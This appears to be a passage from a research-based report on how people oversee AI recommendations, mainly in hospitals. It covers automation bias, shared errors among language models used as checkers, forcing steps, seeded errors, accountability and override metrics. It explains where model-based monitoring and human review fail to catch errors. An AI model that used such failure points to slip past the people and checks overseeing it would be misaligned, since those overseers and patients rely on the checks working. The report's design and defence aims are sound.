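An accuracy statement can also mislead. The 96% figure in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment was false by the second block, and may explain why participants doubted themselves before they doubted the machine. In an earlier face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues told people different accuracy figures for an AI whose real accuracy never changed, and people followed it more when the figure was high. A hospital that displays an accuracy figure has to keep it up to date for its own patients.

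### When the models behind the rating share an error

A rating from other models helps only if they tend to be right when the adviser is wrong. Suppose doctors reject 40% of wrong advice when they see no rating. With a rating, they reject 70% of the wrong advice marked amber or red but only 20% of the wrong advice marked green, because green reassures them. If the other models mark a share s of the wrong advice green, doctors reject 0.7 − 0.5s of it overall. That is 55% when s is 30%, but only 30% when s is 80%, which is worse than with no rating. In this invented example, the rating does harm once s passes 60%.

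Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had developed them. So better models may make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder for another model to catch.

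Consulting more models does not necessarily help a person judge a recommendation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

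Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept the same 1% when their errors are uncorrelated and the same 3.7% when ρ is 0.3.

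The formula shows why choosing models from different families may do little to reduce shared error. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared error rose slightly. The models' error rates also mattered, so a more accurate checker can be better than one whose errors are less correlated.

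A traffic light would be least useful when every model has learned the same mistake from the same source, such as an outdated treatment guideline. Before relying on the ratings, a hospital could test the traffic light on recommendations already known to be wrong and count how many get a green light. Better still, some of the evidence could come from sources other than language models, such as a laboratory result or a fixed rule about drug doses.

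### Offering alternatives or saying nothing

A system that lists several possibilities gives people a reason to compare them, but the possibilities have to differ in the part the system might have got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues' simulated AI always offered four replacements for the same ingredient, so the whole list was useless when it had picked the wrong ingredient.

Everett and colleagues built a more useful system, which listed the doctor's diagnoses and its own in one table, with who had proposed each and the evidence for and against it. They tested it on the same written cases that Goh and colleagues had used when they found that an ordinary chatbot barely helped doctors. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The table was only one part of the system, so it may not account for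 all of the improvement.

A system can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of sudden breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. When the predictions were wrong, showing them lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Replacing them with the message "the model defers to you" recovered part of the lost accuracy.

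But clinicians who saw that message failed to give needed treatment more often than they had with no AI, especially if they had never used AI at work. For these patients, a missed treatment may be worse than an unnecessary one. The clinicians may have taken silence about a disease as a hint that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all confirmed in advance that it didn't mean that. Noti and Chen's selective advice about defendants had a similar side effect, with fewer false alarms but more misses.

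A real system would also be worse at choosing when to withhold a prediction, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites tests in which medical language models often gave an answer even when they were allowed to abstain.

### Practising on known errors

A course on how AI goes wrong costs little money, but training did not fully protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing steps improved diagnosis more than teaching about bias did.

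Practice with feedback may work better than a lecture, but it doesn't always teach people to reject bad advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues had participants solve practice mazes with an AI that made mistakes, and told them at once whether each answer was right. Many still accepted wrong suggestions afterwards.

Airports use a more persistent method, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners regularly have something to find. An employer could do the same with advice. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the employer adds 50 known errors, the error rate rises from one in 50 to about one in 15. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each recommendation would then see an error about every 75 minutes, on average, instead of every four hours. The software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it, and the extra cases would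 take about four hours of staff time. Reviewers might also become too suspicious and reject more correct advice, so the employer would need to track those rejections too.

### What happens when people are in a hurry

The general objection to extra steps is that busy people will skip them, or will stop using good advice because it has become a nuisance. There is direct evidence for both. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first did not follow the procedure on every case. Some pasted in the case without their own answers, even though they knew that someone would read the transcript.

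Among doctors who did follow the procedure, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case than letting the AI go first, which adds up to about half an hour a day for a doctor with 20 patients. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds, so the people who most need a forcing step may have the least time for one.

Measures that help people reject bad advice can also make many of them reject good advice. When Bo and colleagues gave people the steps for estimating the contents of a jar but left them to do the last calculation, the share who ignored bad advice rose from 15% to 43%, but the share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken for their first answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution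 Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and reduce performance and trust.

The objection is therefore strong against a step that adds work to every case. It is much weaker against links to the relevant line of a record or a path that visibly hits a wall, because these save time for anyone who means to check. It is also weaker if the extra step is rare. A hospital could require doctors to decide first only when a treatment is hard to reverse or a laboratory result conflicts with the recommendation. If that applied to one patient in 20, the half hour would fall to a minute and a half.

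Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, which is too short for people to learn which messages they can dismiss. An employer who adopts any of these methods would have to measure again, after several months of ordinary work, how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

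## Records, roles and the power to stop

A well-designed screen may help a nurse see that a recommendation is wrong, but the nurse still needs the authority to refuse it and someone to tell. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power: they can take an action that really changes the system or its effects
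- epistemic access: they know enough to see when to act and what to do
- self-control: they can decide on an action and follow through with it
- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk

Someone who lacks one of these cannot make up for it with the others. The employee at Andon Market knew which mugs the visitors wanted but had no authority to take their money, and so lacked causal power. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day may lack self-control, because the job is so dull that almost anyone's mind would wander. Intentions can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to correct unfair rankings but also invite only the best candidates. If correcting a ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave it as it is.

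According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An employer can therefore test a reviewer's job before anything goes wrong by asking whether it would be fair to blame the reviewer for a missed error. If it would be unfair, the reviewer probably could not have prevented the error.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less involved in the crash than those who had one. These results describe feelings rather than performance, but people who feel uninvolved have little reason to check carefully.

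The four conditions don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. Whether they are met also depends on the design of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links them to work that is stimulating, feels meaningful and leaves people some autonomy. A badly designed job can bore overseers, and Sterz and colleagues warn that it may also lead them to override a system just to feel needed.

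### When a human reviewer becomes an excuse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

Green objects that all of these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, when most studies suggest people do this badly. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct about three times as often as they were.

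The assumption can also make a flawed system look safe. The company behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, acknowledged that the tool could make mistakes and encouraged staff to override it when appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores at sentencing on the grounds that judges could decide how much weight to give them. If a score then misleads a judge, the company can point to its warning and policymakers to the judge's discretion, so neither has much reason to fix the tool or give it up.

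Green's view of the evidence is somewhat too bleak. Green acknowledges that hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, and in the later bail trial, replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions less accurate. But researchers learned this by measuring what people did. An agency could not have learned it from a promise that staff would use their judgement, and a law that lists what overseers must be able to do does not show that they can.

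Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency needs evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before it relies on them to do so. This seems right, and the evidence need not be expensive to gather. A pilot with a few dozen known errors would reveal a lot about whether people catch them.

### What people have to answer for

Accountability here means an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. Someone who expects to justify a decision might check more carefully before making it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) by varying what participants in a flight simulation were accountable for. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

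*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Their automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their performance.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way.

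Merely telling people that they are responsible seems to do little. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants with help from an AI dashboard. Some were told that the system could make errors, some were told that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest received only general information. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of their responsibility did not. In Skitka's report to NASA, participants still left the monitoring to an automated aid after being taught that they were primarily responsible for every decision. A policy that staff "remain responsible" will probably change little unless somebody will ask them about their decisions.

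The effect of accountability also depends on who asks for an explanation, and when. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review which found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience. People who do know the audience may try to please it, and *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) notes that this can lead to worse decisions. For example, a junior doctor may find it safer to follow the software's advice if the head of department chose the software. It would reduce this pressure if a randomly chosen colleague from another ward asked for the explanation instead.

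Employers can hold people accountable for their results or for their reasoning. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, but accountability for reasoning did more to spread useful knowledge. A hospital could get some of both benefits by reviewing some decisions before anyone knows the outcome and others afterwards.

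Accountability can also change how people cooperate with a machine. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people work with an AI partner on a resource-management task. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more resources.

### What a shift change can teach

Hospitals have studied hand-offs between people for years. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a hand-off as a transfer of patient information and accountability. I-PASS is a routine for doctors who hand over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor restates the main points so that the departing doctor can correct mistakes.

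*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions before and after nine North American hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff program on children's wards. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from medical care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. The spoken handoff still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

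The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so something else could have improved care. But the rate of injuries that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which makes a general change in the patients or in the counting a less likely explanation. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although hand-offs improved at all of them, and there was no clear change in medication errors, the most common kind. The programme also included workshops, observation and feedback, so the checklist alone may account for only part of the improvement.

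*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2022) describes the programme's extension to 32 hospitals and more specialties. Reports of harm related to hand-offs fell by 47%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2022), though reports can also fall because staff report less. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that hand-offs remained better for 18 months but saw no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions.

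Getting people to keep using the routine is hard. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. The result is encouraging for AI advice, which already appears on a screen that could hold such a form.

Aviation has a stricter version of the receiver's summary, called read-back. A pilot repeats an instruction, such as an altitude or a runway, and the air traffic controller listens for mistakes. In 1977, on Tenerife, a KLM co-pilot read back a route clearance and added that the aircraft was "now at take-off". The controller had not cleared it to take off. He answered "OK" and then told the crew to stand by, but radio interference obscured everything after "OK". The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died. A read-back works only if someone checks it against the instruction and any correction reaches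 the person who gave it.

Read-back works equally well for the steps that follow AI advice, such as when a nurse repeats a dose to the doctor who ordered it. It is less useful between the doctor and the software. An AI system can restate the question and the facts it used, which might reveal that it has the wrong weight for a child. But a doctor who restates the advice shows only that they understood it, not that the dose is correct.

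A human colleague who hands over a patient has usually seen the patient and been accountable for their care. An AI system has no accountability to pass on, so a person has to be accountable for the patient both before and after the advice arrives.

### A record for one recommendation

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the feedback. The chain has one entry for each hand-off between AI agents, but the idea also suits human intermediaries. Here is what a record for a hypothetical hospital patient might contain.

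| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is this 71-year-old patient developing sepsis? Alert at 02:10 |
| What the system saw | Temperature, pulse, blood pressure and white-cell count up to 01:50; no lactate result |
| Advice and uncertainty | Start a penicillin-type antibiotic; about one in three such alerts on this ward has proved correct |
| What the doctor checked | Examined the patient and heard signs of pneumonia; daughter described a severe reaction to penicillin that is missing from the chart |
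| Decision and reason | Accepted in part: antibiotics now because of the chest signs, but a different drug because of the allergy |
| Who acts next | Night nurse takes blood samples and gives the first dose by 02:40; day doctor reviews the results at 08:00 and decides whether to continue |

Software can fill in the question, the data and the advice, leaving the doctor to record the checks, the decision and the next step. The software has to save the data as they were at the time, because later results could make a reasonable decision look careless. The ward's own record of correct alerts is probably a better guide to uncertainty than the model's confidence score, if somebody keeps that record up to date.

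The layout matters too. In three scenario studies, Skitka showed participants a computer's recommendation and the instrument readings side by side, and told them how reliable each was. Participants showed no general preference for the computer. But those in the flight simulator had to look for the contrary evidence themselves, and many failed to. The record should therefore show a normal blood pressure as prominently as the alert. Participants in the scenario studies also tended to favour whichever source recommended doing something, so the form should offer "wait and repeat the test" as a full option.

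Whether they accept or reject the advice, doctors should give a reason. Privacy International complained that Home Office officials had to explain only their rejections. Sterz and colleagues warn that under such a rule, people who doubt they could justify an override in a report may let the output stand. The reason should also name something another person can check. A reviewer learns nothing from "agree" but can at least compare "heard crackles in the left lung" with the X-ray.

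Keeping these records takes time. If the doctor's part takes 45 seconds, a doctor who receives 40 recommendations a day will spend half an hour on it, and will soon be pasting in the same sentence every time. As with the forcing steps described earlier, a hospital could require the full record only for the riskiest decisions. For the others, software could pick a few at random and prompt the doctor to explain them straight afterwards. Doctors would then have some reason to be ready to explain every decision, because they wouldn't know in advance which ones would be picked.

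Staff may also fear that the record will become evidence against them. The record should therefore include how many patients the doctor was covering and how long they had to decide. If a hospital gave one doctor 60 patients for the night, the record should make that as easy to see as the doctor's mistake.

### Someone who sees the whole plan

Good records of individual steps can fail to show a fault in how the steps fit together. Suppose an AI system plans a patient's return home. A doctor changes the prescriptions, a driver takes the patient home on Monday afternoon, and an engineer installs an oxygen machine on Tuesday morning. Everyone does their task correctly, but the patient spends Monday night without oxygen.

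A plan owner, such as a senior discharge nurse, would see all the tasks together and could stop the plan. The conditions for effective oversight apply to this person too. A plan owner who has to ask a committee before stopping anything lacks causal power, and one whose bonus depends on emptying beds has a conflicting intention.

The plan owner should review the combined plan before the first task goes out, and again after any important change. Even ten tasks form 45 pairs, so nobody will consider every combination. Simple software can check for clashes between dates or drugs, while the plan owner concentrates on the order of the tasks and on steps that would be hard to undo. The AI system that wrote the plan should not be its only checker, because it may repeat its mistake.

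Each task should also come with a statement of its purpose. An engineer told to "install an oxygen machine on Tuesday morning" has no reason to question the date. If the instruction adds that the patient needs oxygen day and night and gets home on Monday, the engineer can see that the patient would spend Monday night without it. In the earlier formula, the statement raises d, each person's chance of noticing a problem. Someone with a harmful plan could lie about its purpose, but workers could compare the lie with the task, and investigators could find it later.

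The engineer then needs a way to raise the doubt with the plan owner without going through the AI system. In the earlier example, five people stopped a harmful plan 41% of the time when anyone who noticed a problem had a 50% chance of speaking up in time. If a better channel raised that chance to 90%, they would stop it 63% of the time.

Making it easier to object also produces more false alarms, so a doubt should not automatically stop the plan. In Toyota's car factories, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord that calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't solve the problem in time. A phone call to the discharge nurse could work much the same way and settle most doubts in a minute.

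Stopping a half-finished plan can do harm, so the plan should include a safe way to stop at each stage. For this patient, that might mean another night in hospital. A deputy should see as much of the plan as the plan owner does and have the same power to stop it, in case the owner is absent or is the source of the problem. Restarting the plan could require both of them to agree.

These suggestions draw on other kinds of work and still need testing on plans written by AI. The main practical risk is overload. A discharge nurse who is responsible for 50 plans a day will have little time to read any of them, and may approve them as automatically as everyone else.

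### Reasons to show people less

Giving everyone the whole plan would make faults easier to notice, but it would also expose a lot of private information. A driver, for example, does not need to know a patient's diagnosis. Access should also be limited for security, so that a thief who breaks into one worker's account learns about only one task. Limits support separation of duties and blinded drug trials, and they spare people from reading irrelevant pages.

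An organisation can reconcile much of this by separating a task's purpose from the personal details behind it. The oxygen engineer needs to know the address, the arrival time and that the patient cannot go without oxygen, but not the name of the disease. The plan owner needs to know the order and purpose of every task, but can often do without names and full medical histories. Software can log who opens the complete plan, so that people with wide access cannot browse it without leaving a record.

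Sometimes a plan's purpose has to stay secret, as in a fraud investigation. Workers could then receive the name of someone who has reviewed the whole plan and a way to ask that person for another review. This protects people less well than telling workers the purpose, because the workers have to trust a judgement they cannot check. The less the workers can see, the stronger the case for a reviewer from outside the team that wants the plan to succeed.

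### Measuring whether anyone is checking

An override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, is easy to collect but easily misread. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 yes/no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each rejects 50.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 5 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
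| Errors after review | 20 | 90 |

The system alone would make 50 errors, so Reviewer A prevents 30 and Reviewer B adds 40. A target for the override rate would be useless here, because both reviewers would meet it. A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If it falls from 5% to 0.5% after a software update, either the software has improved or people have stopped checking, and a manager should find out which.

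Time per decision can show that a check did not happen. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation in four seconds has not read a three-page file. A long decision time is only weak evidence of a check, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. The share of very fast decisions is therefore more useful than the average time.

Seeded errors, the planted mistakes described earlier as a way to train reviewers, also measure the reviewers' catch rate directly. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the true rate is probably between about 45% and 75%, which is still a wide range but narrower than the one from the earlier audit of natural errors. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the system has actually made, because reviewers may do well on obvious ones and miss the rest. The employer also has to count how much correct advice the same reviewers reject.

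Outcomes after overrides are the most relevant of these measures but the hardest to interpret. Doctors tend to override advice in unusual cases, so those patients may do worse even when the doctors are right. Independent reviewers could judge a random sample of accepted and rejected advice without knowing which was which. An organisation that caps an adviser's influence by deciding some cases without its advice can also choose those cases at random and compare their outcomes with the rest.

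Someone then has to act on the results. Few participants in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment reported a failing AI without prompting, so a hospital should not wait for a doctor to complain. It could decide in advance that if reviewers catch fewer than half of the seeded errors two months in a row, a named manager must give the reviewers more time, change the design or switch the system off. If the catch rate stays low, the hospital should judge the system by how safe it would be with no reviewer.
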